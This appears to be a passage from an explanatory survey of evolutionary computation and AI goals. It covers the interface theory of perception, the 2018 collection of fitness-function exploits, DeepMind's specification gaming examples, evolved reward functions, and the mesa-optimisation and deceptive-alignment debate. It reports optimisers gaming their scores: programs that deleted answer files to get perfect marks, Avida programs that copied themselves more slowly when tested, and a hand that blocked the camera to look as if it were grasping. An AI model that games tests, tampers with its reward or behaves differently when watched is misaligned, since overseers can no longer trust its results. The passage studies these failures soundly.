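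The payoffs also have to be smooth, meaning that similar amounts have similar value, or an agent gains little by keeping the amounts in order. If an agent can perceive more features than it has goals, it could tune one feature to each goal. Berke and colleagues accept that the interface theory may fit animals with few goals, and suggest the dung beetle as a possible example.

In 2012, before these experiments, Hoffman and Singh considered the possibility of several goals and wrote that they saw no principled reason why more payoff functions should produce veridical perception. They called it an open question until someone built detailed models. In Berke and colleagues' models, a division that suits one goal often hides a difference that matters for another, which supplies such a reason for agents with fixed colours and smooth payoffs.

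### The larger claim about reality

Hoffman and colleagues extend their conclusion beyond colours and quantities, saying that space, time and physical objects are also parts of the human interface and almost certainly do not exist in that form in objective reality. In their view, a person who sees a snake should take it seriously and keep away, just as a computer user should not carelessly drag an icon to the trash. But the person should not assume that anything long and brown exists when no one is looking. In their reply to commentaries, they add that neurons are also icons and therefore cause nothing.

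The simulations do not test this claim. In each one, the researchers specify a world in which amounts of water have a real order and squares have real positions. They can say that a mapping distorts this world only because they know what the world is like. Their results are about which distinctions an agent keeps when its perception is limited, not whether the world outside the computer contains quantities or space.

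The 2013 article points out that Robby forages well without representing that its world is a two-dimensional grid. This shows that an agent can act successfully without representing space, but selection did not remove an accurate sense of space from Robby, because the designers never gave Robby one.

Anderson objected that the theory takes a God's-eye view of the world. Hoffman and colleagues replied that they avoid this by leaving the set *W* unspecified, so that their definitions cover any possible world. The definitions do, but running a simulation requires specifying *W*, the payoffs and the cost of information, and all three affect which strategy wins.

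They also cite quantum physics experiments, which they interpret as showing that objects have no definite properties until someone observes them. These experiments do not involve natural selection, and physicists interpret them in several ways.

Berke and colleagues go beyond their simulations in the opposite direction when they conclude that people "perceive the world as it is, after all". Even their most successful agents saw only two colours, and the agents evolved to distinguish smaller amounts from larger ones because the researchers had built a world in which amounts have an order and similar amounts have similar value.

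## Fitness functions satisfied in unintended ways: the cases collected in 2018

In the perception experiments, researchers chose the payoffs deliberately and then checked which colours evolved, but in other work they often learned what their fitness function rewarded only by watching the highest-scoring agents. In 2018 Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and about fifty co-authors published a collection of such surprises. It includes the light-seeking robots that drove in loops, the six-legged robot that walked without its feet, and the disabled gripper that still picked up a box.

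### How the cases were gathered

The organisers used mailing lists for digital evolution researchers to ask for anecdotes. They received 90 submissions, chose 32, and made everyone behind a chosen submission a co-author. According to Lehman and colleagues, most of these stories had until then circulated only by word of mouth. A researcher who discovered an exploit would usually fix the error, repeat the experiment and publish only the final version. Lehman and colleagues released the collection as a preprint in 2018 and published it in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020.

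They sorted the cases into four categories:

- *Misspecified fitness functions*: the score rewards something other than what the researcher wanted.
- *Unintended debugging*: a candidate scores well because of an error in the software or hardware, and so brings the error to light.
- *Exceeded expectations*: the solution is valid, but the researcher had not considered it or had thought it impossible.
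- *Convergence with biology*: the result resembles something in nature, as Tierra's parasites did.

### Why a loophole can be easier to reach than the solution

A fitness function usually measures a proxy, a quantity the researcher expects to rise with the result they want. Speed, for example, is a proxy for walking. The two go together in the animals a researcher has in mind, but a search also produces bodies that no one anticipated, and some of them move fast without walking.

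The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in British monetary policy. Goodhart's law, in its usual form, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. People who game a target generally know they are doing it, but in artificial evolution no one has to notice the loophole, because selection copies any candidate with a high score.

Lehman and colleagues add that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended result. A search that makes small random changes reaches a solution more easily when few parts have to be right and every step towards it raises the score. Karl Sims's virtual creatures are a good example.

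### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

Sims built his creatures from connected blocks in a simulated physical world and evolved their bodies together with their controllers. To breed walkers, he scored each creature by its average speed along the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over. Some turned somersaults, which carried them further.

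Taller creatures scored higher because they travelled farther when they fell. When a rigid tower topples without sliding, its centre ends up about half the tower's height from where it started. Over ten seconds, a 2-metre tower therefore averages about 0.1 metres per second, and a 20-metre tower about 1 metre per second. Any mutation that lengthens the body raises the score, even if the creature has no working muscles. Walking requires limbs, joints and timing that fit together, so a creature with only some of these may score nothing.

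Sims fixed the test by letting each creature collapse before he measured its speed. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. The creatures that evolved after that crawled, hopped and shuffled. The problem recurred when he made pairs of creatures compete for a cube, because a tall creature could take the cube by falling on it. He let these creatures settle first too, and made taller ones start further away.

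Peter Krcah, who bred the swimming creature with the useless fin, later tried to evolve jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. But occasionally the highest-scoring creature was a tall tower that did not move.

Krcah then changed the score to measure how far the block that started closest to the ground rose above it. Some creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. A motionless tower now scored nothing, but tall bodies still had an advantage because a longer pole lifted its foot higher.

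Sims had scored jumping by the height of whichever part was lowest at that moment, so the upturned pole would have earned nothing while its head was on the ground. Some of his jumpers still satisfied the rule in another unintended way, which depended on an error in the simulator.

### Movement powered by simulator errors

If a creature knocked two corners of its body together in a certain way, Sims's program miscalculated the collision and threw the creature into the air. His swimming creatures exploited a different error. A simulator calculates motion in small time steps, and Sims first used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This method is accurate enough for slow movements but not for fast ones.

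The effect is easy to calculate for a weight on a frictionless spring, whose energy should stay the same. With the Euler method, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (ω × Δ*t*)²

where Δ*t* is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that swings once per second gains about 48% in energy every second. If it swings five times per second, its energy grows more than ten-thousandfold in the same time.

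Sims's swimmers exploited errors in the simulation by twitching small body parts very quickly, which let them swim at impossible speeds. The simulator he described in 1994 used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the length of its time steps. Once he had removed these errors, the creatures evolved ways of swimming and jumping that obeyed the laws of physics.

Other contributors to the collection met comparable errors:

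| Task | How candidates scored well | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Make a soft robot move | The simulator took longer time steps for small bodies. Robots shrank to a few cells, sank into the ground between steps, and moved on the force that pushed them out. | The team raised the minimum size, increased the damping and changed the time steps. |
| Stop an aircraft on a carrier gently | The brakes applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the program recorded it as zero. | Robert Feldt traced the error, and the case led to work on using evolution to find software faults. |
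| Win at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | The player made a move extremely far away. Opposing programs enlarged their boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed. | The player won many matches. |
| Find a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | All the atoms occupied the same point. | Physicists corrected their model, the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. |

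The carbon model had worked well for the physicists because they had never applied it to atoms in the same place. Experts leave many such possibilities out of a score or a model because they would never consider them.

### Program repair that passed the tests

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution and scores each candidate program by the number of tests it passes. The sorting program that always returned an empty list came from an evaluation of GenProg at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A test that required the output to contain the same numbers as the input would have rejected that program. The test writers had in mind human programmers, who would be unlikely to submit such a repair.

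In another experiment, researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the files, and when the scoring code found no answers to compare against, it gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

A third score limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time because they calculated nothing.

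According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers eventually obtained working repairs in all these cases by changing the score or forbidding certain actions. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), GenProg's creators Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues value the system mainly as proof that a computer can generate useful repairs for non-trivial faults.

### Networks that ignored the food

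Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied how a neural network can learn something new without losing what it already knows. Their agents received a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation, so an agent could not inherit the knowledge of which ones to eat and had to learn it during its life.

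The best networks, however, had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of their sensor input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could choose correctly by doing the opposite of whatever had just been correct, without using any information about the objects.

The researchers fixed this by presenting the objects in random order. The next object is then equally likely to be food or poison, so the alternating rule is right only half the time. The fix worked at once because it removed the regularity instead of penalising one way of using it. The researchers could not have found the problem from the score alone, but noticed it because the networks looked too simple for the task.

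### Organisms that copied themselves more slowly under test

Charles Ofria was using Avida to study programs with a high mutation rate. Such a program can do well by copying itself faster or by resisting damage from mutations. Ofria wanted to study resistance on its own, so he tried to stop the programs from becoming faster.

Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level at first, as he expected, but then began to rise.

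The test environment supplied the same input numbers every time, while the inputs in the normal environment varied. Programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received the test inputs. Ofria's rule had selected for this behavior because it deleted every mutant that was faster in the test, so a faster program could spread only if its speed did not show there.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Whether some programs performed the tasks that earned processor time now depended on the random inputs. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test without revealing its speed. Ofria tested only new mutants, so exact copies of a program that had passed were not tested.

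His final fix dropped the separate test. Instead, he tracked the actual copying rates along each line of descent and removed any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had. This worked because he now measured the programs in the same place they ran. As with the Lausanne robots, the misleading behaviour required no intention.

### A million points in Q*bert

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour while enemies give chase. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved neural networks to play it and seven other Atari games. They used an evolution strategy based on methods from the 1970s:

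1. Start with one network, described by a list θ of about 1.7 million numbers.
2. Make 798 variants by adding different random noise to θ.
3. Play one game with each variant and rank the variants by points.
4. Move θ towards the 50 best variants, then return to the second step.

The last step follows the formula

new θ = θ + σ × (*w*<sub>1</sub>ε<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>50</sub>ε<sub>50</sub>)

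Here ε<sub>1</sub> is the noise that produced the best variant, ε<sub>50</sub> is the noise that produced the fiftieth-best, and σ sets the size of the changes. The weights *w* add up to 1 and fall quickly with rank, from about 8% for the best variant to about 0.02% for the fiftieth.

Two exploits evolved. In one, the player repeatedly jumped off the pyramid so that an enemy followed it to its death. In the other, the player finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed until the experiment's time limit ended the game. The score reached nearly a million; Lehman and colleagues give the previous record as around 24,000. The on-screen counter stops at 99,999, so it restarted from zero many times.

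The million-point result was not typical. Of the three networks the team trained on Q*bert, the one that used this error scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation games, which differed only in their opening moments. It averaged about 263,000 points, while the other two averaged about 17,000 and 5,000. The team did not repair anything, since the goal was to score as many points as possible.

The two published accounts also disagree about the jumping exploit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life but earns enough points from the enemy's death to gain a new one. The 2018 collection, which Chrabaszcz co-wrote, attributes the exploit to a known bug that keeps the game from counting the lost life. If the first account is right, the exploit was an odd consequence of the game's rules and didn't require a bug.

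### What selected anecdotes can establish

A single well-documented case proves that an exploit can occur, so the collection refutes the idea that a sensible-looking score and an experienced designer are enough to prevent one. Many of the cases have a known cause, and the behaviour usually disappeared when the researchers removed the cause. Some have a visual record, such as the outtakes that Sims describes in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* as showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

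The collection cannot show how often exploits occur, because it is what Lehman and colleagues call a selection of "greatest hits", and no one counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Its 90 surprises would be 9% of the total if the contributors had run a thousand experiments between them, but only 0.009% if they had run a million. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, but they base this on the shared experience of practitioners rather than a measured rate.

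Researchers submitted the stories they found most striking, which makes exploits look more frequent and more ingenious than they are. But other exploits are missing from the record, because ordinary publications leave out most failed attempts and no one can submit an exploit that no one noticed. Researchers noticed several of the exploits because the scores were implausibly good. Krcah's creatures improved tenfold, GenProg's broken programs suddenly got perfect scores, and Feldt's brakes worked almost immediately. An exploit that earns only a moderately good score is less likely to arouse suspicion.

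To measure frequency, researchers need to check every result, not just the strange ones. Some did this for program repair by running GenProg and three other repair tools on faulty programs from a standard benchmark, then comparing the accepted repairs with formal specifications of what the programs should do. In the scenarios they studied, the tools were significantly more likely to accept a false repair than to produce a real one. This is much stronger evidence about frequency than the story of the empty list, but it applies only to those tools and tests. For evolutionary computation as a whole, Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners, but note that a survey would still rely on people's reports of their own surprise.

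### From misspecified fitness functions to specification gaming

Lehman and colleagues linked their cases to research on AI safety, where others were already studying how a system can earn rewards in harmful ways. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind collected about 60 examples of such exploits, which they call specification gaming, from various kinds of AI. Their collection, described in *Specification gaming* (2020), combines existing lists with new contributions.

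Many of their examples come from reinforcement learning, the method used to train the simulated agents to use their evolved eyes. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block over instead. Krcah's second jumping score had the same flaw, because it also measured the height of one part, which rose when the object turned upside down.

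Reinforcement learning has its own loopholes, because designers often add intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent received points for hitting green blocks on the course, and learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Designers can avoid this by giving every situation a value and rewarding only the change in value, a method called potential-based rewards. A boat that moves through situations worth 1, 2 and 3 and then returns to the first receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 points, so circling earns nothing.

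Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator errors are relevant outside simulators because the underlying problem is a false assumption, and designers also make false assumptions about the real world. For example, the designer of a traffic management system may assume that the road network's software has no security flaws.

They also discuss reward tampering, in which an agent changes the reward itself or whatever determines it. They write that an agent in an isolated simulator cannot do this, but one that acts in the real world might. The program that deleted GenProg's answer files is a simple early example. The program did not need to be advanced, because the researchers had left the answers where it could delete them.

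Krakovna and colleagues expect accurate specifications to matter more as algorithms improve, because a better search can find intricate loopholes that a weaker one would miss. The Q*bert results fit this view. The best network averaged 8,000 points after the equivalent of one hour of training, and the million-point games appeared only in the five-hour results. But one game is little evidence for a general trend, and longer training also improved many of the networks that used no bug.

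One response is to let an AI system learn the reward from human judgements, since people can often recognise a good result more easily than they can define one. The learned reward is still a proxy, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) warns that a system that optimises such a proxy may overlook side effects or seek power.

Evaluators can also be wrong. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated agents regularly, which is how Krcah discovered the somersault. But Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which watching did not help, because the reward depended on what the evaluator believed they saw. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead hovered between the object and the camera, so the hand appeared to be holding it.

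## Goals that evolve inside learning agents, from 1991 to the alignment debate

In most of the experiments so far, the agent itself never used the score. An agent that learns during its life needs a standard of its own to tell whether its last action made things better or worse. Tiwary and colleagues supplied that standard when they wrote the training rewards for their seeing agents. A researcher can instead put the standard in the genotype and let selection shape it. The result is an evolved goal, an internal standard by which the agent learns or chooses, and it can differ from whatever decides which agents reproduce. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have debated whether training could give AI systems goals of their own in a similar way.

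### Ackley and Littman's inherited evaluations

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992, often dated 1991), Ackley and Littman placed agents in a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores that hunted the agents, trees to hide in, and walls. The world had no fitness function. Agents died when they ran out of energy or health and reproduced when they had enough energy.

Each agent had two small neural networks that received the same sensor readings. The *evaluation network* turned the readings into a single number, which rated how good the situation was. The agent inherited its weights, and they stayed the same for life. The *action network* chose the moves. The agent inherited its starting weights too, but learning then changed them:

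1. The evaluation network rates the current situation.
2. The action network picks a move.
3. The evaluation network rates the new situation.
4. If the rating has risen, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the move in similar situations. If it has fallen, the agent becomes less likely to do so.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world because the original article left out many settings. In their version, an agent can see a plant up to four squares away. The plant's signal is 1 when it is adjacent and falls steadily to 0.5 at four squares, so an agent that steps from three squares away to two raises the signal from 0.67 to 0.83. If the evaluation network gives that signal a positive weight, the rating rises and the agent learns to approach plants. With a negative weight, the agent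 learns to walk away from food, and learning better makes it starve sooner. No one tells the agents that plants are good, but the weight stays positive because agents with a negative one tend to die before they reproduce.

Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution survived better than populations with only one. They ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit, until it died out. They compared how fast its genes changed to see which ones selection was maintaining. A gene that matters changes slowly because most mutations to it are harmful, while a gene that codes for nothing drifts freely.

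Early in the run, the genes for evaluating plants changed slowly. Later they changed faster, and the genes for inborn responses to plants changed slowly instead. By then, agents were born with a tendency to approach plants and had less need to learn it, so a faulty evaluation of plants did less damage. This is the Baldwin effect, in which learning a behaviour helps it later become inborn.

Ackley and Littman linked the population's extinction to a related effect they called shielding, in which one part of an agent makes up for a harmful gene in another part, so selection cannot easily remove it. An inherited goal can therefore deteriorate while the agent's behaviour still looks sound.

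### Learning and evolution measured separately

Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each kind of population 4,000 times. Each run ended after 2,000 steps, or earlier if every agent died.

| Agents | Average survival of the population, in steps | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
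| Fixed random weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random walk | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

The ranking agrees with the original claim that combining learning and evolution works best. But learning accounts for most of the gain, and evolution without learning did slightly worse than moving at random. One likely reason is that the runs were short, which gave selection little time to improve anything. The short runs also make the experiment a poor test of evolved goals. Populations that learned from evaluations not shaped by selection survived nearly as long as those whose evaluations could evolve.

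The form of the controller mattered more than the evolution of goals. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced both networks with short lists of weighted rules, populations with learning and evolution survived about 200 steps longer. Populations that used rule lists with learning alone also outlasted those that used neural networks with both learning and evolution.

### Evaluations that distort the world

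Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, explain why learning cannot supply all of an agent's goals. Learning needs a standard for which changes are improvements. Because a learned standard would need another standard to guide its learning, and so on, at least one must be inborn.

They also thought that Ackley and Littman had made the task fairly easy, because the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these largely determined which agents survived and reproduced. Their own agents had no such inputs. One of their worlds has 16 states, numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, and each of four actions flips one digit. A state with two 1s adds a point of fitness, a state with three or four subtracts one, and a state with fewer than two has no effect. An agent in state 0111 is losing fitness and can gain by flipping any of its 1s. It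 senses only the four digits, so the ability to tell good patterns from bad has to evolve.

In some simulations, the agents evolved evaluations accurate enough to guide learning. The evaluations were also systematically wrong, and the errors often helped. Some errors made important features of the world easier to learn, and others directly encoded a useful strategy. Batali and Grundy point to a similar result from 1993, in which Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi evolved networks that generated their own teaching signals. The signals were useful, but an observer could not have predicted them.

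### The optimal reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a general definition. They separate two quantities that work on reinforcement learning usually treats as one. *Fitness*, written *F*(*h*), is a score for an agent's whole life history *h*, which includes every situation it met and everything it did. *Reward* is the signal that the agent receives at each step and learns from. The optimal reward for a given learner is

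*r*\* = the *r* in *R* that gives the highest average *F*(*h*)

Here *R* is the set of reward functions under consideration, and the average is over many lives in worlds drawn from some range. The optimal reward depends on the learner as well as the worlds, so two agents that learn differently can have different optimal rewards for the same fitness function. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) developed the framework further and presented it as an account of where motivation comes from.

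### Why a thirsty agent learns better if thirst hurts

The main example is a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and these corners differ between worlds. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating stops its hunger for one step. Drinking stops its thirst, which then has a one-in-ten chance of returning at each step. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness rises by one for every step without hunger during a life of 75,000 steps, and drinking itself adds nothing.

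Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q* of how good each action is in each state. After every step it updates one estimate:

new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (reward + 0.99 × best *Q* in the next state)

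The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. With 36 squares, four combinations of hunger and thirst, and six actions, the agent has to learn 864 estimates.

If the agent's reward is its fitness, 1 when it isn't hungry and 0 when it is, its first drink teaches it nothing, because the reward is 0 and the estimates for the next state are still close to 0. Only eating brings a reward, and each update passes the value of a meal back one step. Water and food are at least 5 moves apart, or 10 if they are in opposite corners. The agent avoids thirst for 10 steps only about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), so on many early trips from the water it becomes thirsty again before it can eat.

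With the best reward, a drink benefits the agent almost immediately, because the penalty for each hungry step falls from 0.05 to 0.01. A drink keeps thirst away for ten steps on average, which reduces the total penalty by about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 points. A meal gains about 0.5, and the agent can often eat more than once before thirst returns, so eating still earns more than drinking. If the penalty for thirst were ten times as large, one drink would be worth about eight meals, and the agent could score well on its own reward by staying beside the water.

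The results fit this arithmetic. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only penalties close to that value helped. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more often, but those agents ate too rarely.

Even for rewards based only on hunger, the exact numbers mattered. A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise did very badly, while one that could also be negative for hunger did better. Singh and colleagues think this is because the agent's estimates of how good each action is start close to zero. If hunger gives a negative reward, every action the agent has tried looks worse than the untried ones, so it keeps exploring.

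The best reward differs from fitness because the agent is limited. An agent that knew the world and could plan perfectly would do at least as well with fitness itself as its goal. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis therefore treat the choice of an internal reward as a way to make up for these limits.

### Agents that play with boxes

In a second world, food is inside two boxes. The agent must open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. In one version of the experiment, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, so nothing it does in that time can raise its fitness.

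The best of 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant than a closed one. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty, and collected food at nearly full speed as soon as it appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning to open boxes at that point. An observer who saw only the first half of the successful agents' lives would probably call them curious or playful, and could not guess from their behaviour that fitness depended on food.

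### Evolved reward programs and recent experiments

Singh and colleagues tested every reward function on a list. In 2010 Scott Niekum, Andrew Barto and Lee Spector instead searched for reward functions with genetic programming. Their candidates were small programs that could combine any features of the agent's state to compute a reward, whereas Singh and colleagues had decided beforehand that the reward could depend only on hunger and thirst. Niekum's team scored each program by the fitness of agents that learned from its rewards. Agents learned better from the evolved rewards than from the reward that simply described the task. The team expected the method to be most useful when worlds vary or change over time, or when agents' lives are short.

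The search for rewards does not require evolution. Barto (2010) used gradient ascent, the counterpart of the method that trains most neural networks, to calculate how small changes to the reward would affect an agent's fitness and adjust the reward step by step. Starting from a random reward, this method found high-performing ones in both the hungry-thirsty world and the boxes world.

More recent work lets goals change during a population's lifetime. Bailey (2025), in a later version of *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), placed reinforcement learning agents in a simple ecosystem with a simplified form of evolution. The agents' reward function changed as they learned, without outside help. The population gave up a behaviour that its original reward favoured but that had become harmful, and it responded appropriately to objects it had not encountered before.

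*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a related experiment without any reward. A population of tiny controllers takes turns steering a simulated body. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs out twenty times more slowly near food. When it runs out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes its place. In one world, the share of time spent near food rose from about 3% to between 68% and 86%. In an easier world, the controllers instead evolved a constant backward push, a physical trick that worked without the sensors.

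Selection clearly produced food-seeking behaviour, and the preprint calls what evolved a "drive", but it is not an evolved goal in the sense of Ackley and Littman's evaluation network, which the agent itself consults. Each controller has only twenty numbers, which turn sensor readings directly into movement, and none of them is used to rate a situation as good or bad.

### Learned optimisers

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors applied to modern machine learning the distinction between a goal and the process that selects it. Their paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, calls the training process the *base optimiser* and the score it improves the *base objective*. Training may produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning it searches possible actions or plans for those that rate highly by an objective represented inside it. They call such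 a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*.

Optimisation can produce things that are not themselves optimisers. A bottle cap holds water in well because someone designed it to, but it does not search for ways to do so. A trained network could likewise consist only of useful heuristics.

Human evolution is their main example of the other case. Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies, yet people mostly use their brains to plan for and pursue other things, such as food, comfort, friends and children. Few people try to leave as many copies of their genes as possible, and many use contraception.

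The exploits collected in 2018 came mostly from scores that did not capture what the designer wanted. Hubinger and colleagues call this a failure of *outer alignment*. *Inner alignment* is the further problem of making the network's own objective match the score. They give two main reasons why it might not:

- Several objectives can recommend the same behaviour throughout training, so the score cannot tell them apart.
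- A substitute can be easier to use than the real objective. A baby that stubs its toe feels pain at once. A baby that cared only about spreading its genes would first have to work out how a sore toe affects its chances.

The penalty for thirst in the hungry-thirsty world is a small example of the second reason. The same world can also illustrate the first, through a calculation that no one seems to have tested in simulation. In the best reward, being fed is worth 0.5 without thirst and 1.0 with it. An agent becomes fed but thirsty only when thirst returns just after a meal, about one time in ten, so a meal is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55 points on average. If being fed but thirsty were worth −1.0 instead, a meal would still be worth 0.35, and the agent would probably behave much the same.

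If the rules changed so that thirsty agents could eat, this value would determine how well the agent did, although it hardly mattered before. With a value of 1.0, the agent would learn to stay at the food and eat constantly, which is also best for its fitness. With −1.0, it would avoid eating while thirsty and keep walking back to the water.

### The case against the comparison with evolution

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in essays from 2022 and 2023 that human evolution is a poor guide to how AI systems will acquire goals. His main objection is that evolution selects genomes rather than training minds directly. A genome specifies a body, a way of learning and some inborn rewards. Each brain then learns over a lifetime, and most of what it learns is lost at death. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network itself in response to what the network has just done.

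On this view, AI training is better compared to the learning that takes place within one person's life. People tend to acquire a taste for what has rewarded them. Pope uses ice cream, a standard example of human desires departing from evolution's "aim". People like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding. They are new minds with different experiences from their ancestors, not ancestors who carried a finished set of values into a world with ice cream, so the example does not show a trained mind behaving unexpectedly in new surroundings.

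Pope also disputes what the researcher Nate Soares calls the sharp left turn, the idea that AI systems might suddenly become far more capable without their good behaviour keeping up. Supporters of the idea point out that human abilities grew very quickly compared with the pace of genetic evolution. Pope attributes this to culture, which let people pass on what they had learned instead of losing it with each generation. Pope argues that AI training never lost learning in this way, so it cannot make the same jump by fixing the problem.

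Another critic, Jacob Cannell, questioned in 2023 whether evolution had failed at all, since there are about eight billion people, which looks like success by the standard of copying genes. Soares had argued in 2022 that people are not trying to maximise their genetic fitness and would behave very differently if they were.

### Replies from the other side

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still relied on the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude from it that a process that selects for outward results can produce a mind that wants something else. Evolution favoured eating energy-rich food, and people ended up liking sweetness enough to invent calorie-free sweeteners. This lesson does not depend on evolution and gradient descent working in the same way. But a single example cannot show how often such a mismatch occurs or how large it will be.

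Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety with models of the brain, had argued in 2021 that learning within a lifetime is the better comparison, but he does not find it reassuring. If developers build systems that learn like a brain, they have to write the inborn drives that evolution gave people, and no one knows how to write a drive that reliably leads to kindness.

Another reply is that gradient training can also have two levels. Some networks learn while they run, using their internal activity to store recent events while their weights stay fixed. Training then selects a way of learning, much as evolution does, and whatever standard guides that learning could differ from the training score.

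Experiments on trained networks can test some of this without any comparison. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues used gradient descent to train agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran capably to the end of the level and ignored the coin. The reward was for reaching the coin, but during training an agent that simply went right would also earn it. The agents' behaviour followed the wrong rule, but the experiment does not show that they searched for plans or represented a goal.

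### What evolved agents can settle

The experiments with evolved rewards support part of what Hubinger and colleagues claim. Selection on results alone can favour agents whose internal standard differs from the one used to select them, and in these small worlds researchers can inspect the internal standard and measure the difference. Agents whose reward differed from fitness achieved higher fitness than agents that tried to maximise fitness directly, so a mismatch between goal and score is not a sign of failure in the world where the goal evolved. Cannell's point about the size of the human population and Soares's reply are both compatible with this.

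Pope's objection still holds in a narrower form. Barto's gradient method found rewards similar to those found by the other searches, so the important distinction is between shaping a learner's goals and shaping its behaviour directly, not between evolution and gradients. Ackley, Littman, Singh and the others all shaped goals. Their results apply most naturally to systems in which one process sets the goals and another learns from them, and hardly apply to a network that gradient descent adjusts after every action.

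The experiments also leave open whether a goal would appear in agents that were not designed to have one. Ackley and Littman built an evaluation network into every agent, and Singh and colleagues gave theirs a learning rule that needs a reward, so evolution only had to set the numerical values. Hubinger and colleagues worry about networks that develop an objective and a search procedure that no one built in. Beer's agent gives reason to doubt that networks must develop these, since it told circles from diamonds without any part that represented either.

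These agents also cannot show what a more capable system would do with its goal. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *deceptive alignment* for a network that understands it is in training and behaves well so that training will not change its objective. An agent in the hungry-thirsty world has no information about the search that chose its reward, and no action that could affect it. Ofria's Avida programs did behave differently under test, but this was a fixed response to certain inputs, and the programs had no goal to protect.

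## Evolution driven by language models, 2023 to 2026

In the rebuilt Picbreeder, a language model chose the parents, but the mutations were still random. Other researchers use language models to make the mutations. The model reads a candidate that has done well and writes a changed version, which a test then scores. The candidates are texts, such as computer programs, prompts (written instructions for a language model), personality descriptions, or an agent's entire code.

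### Mutations that draw on human knowledge

A small random change to a neural network's weights usually alters its behaviour only slightly, but a random change to a program's code often stops it from running. Researchers who evolved programs therefore had to write special rules for mutation and crossover. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues point out in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that such rules are hard to design and may miss important features of a problem.

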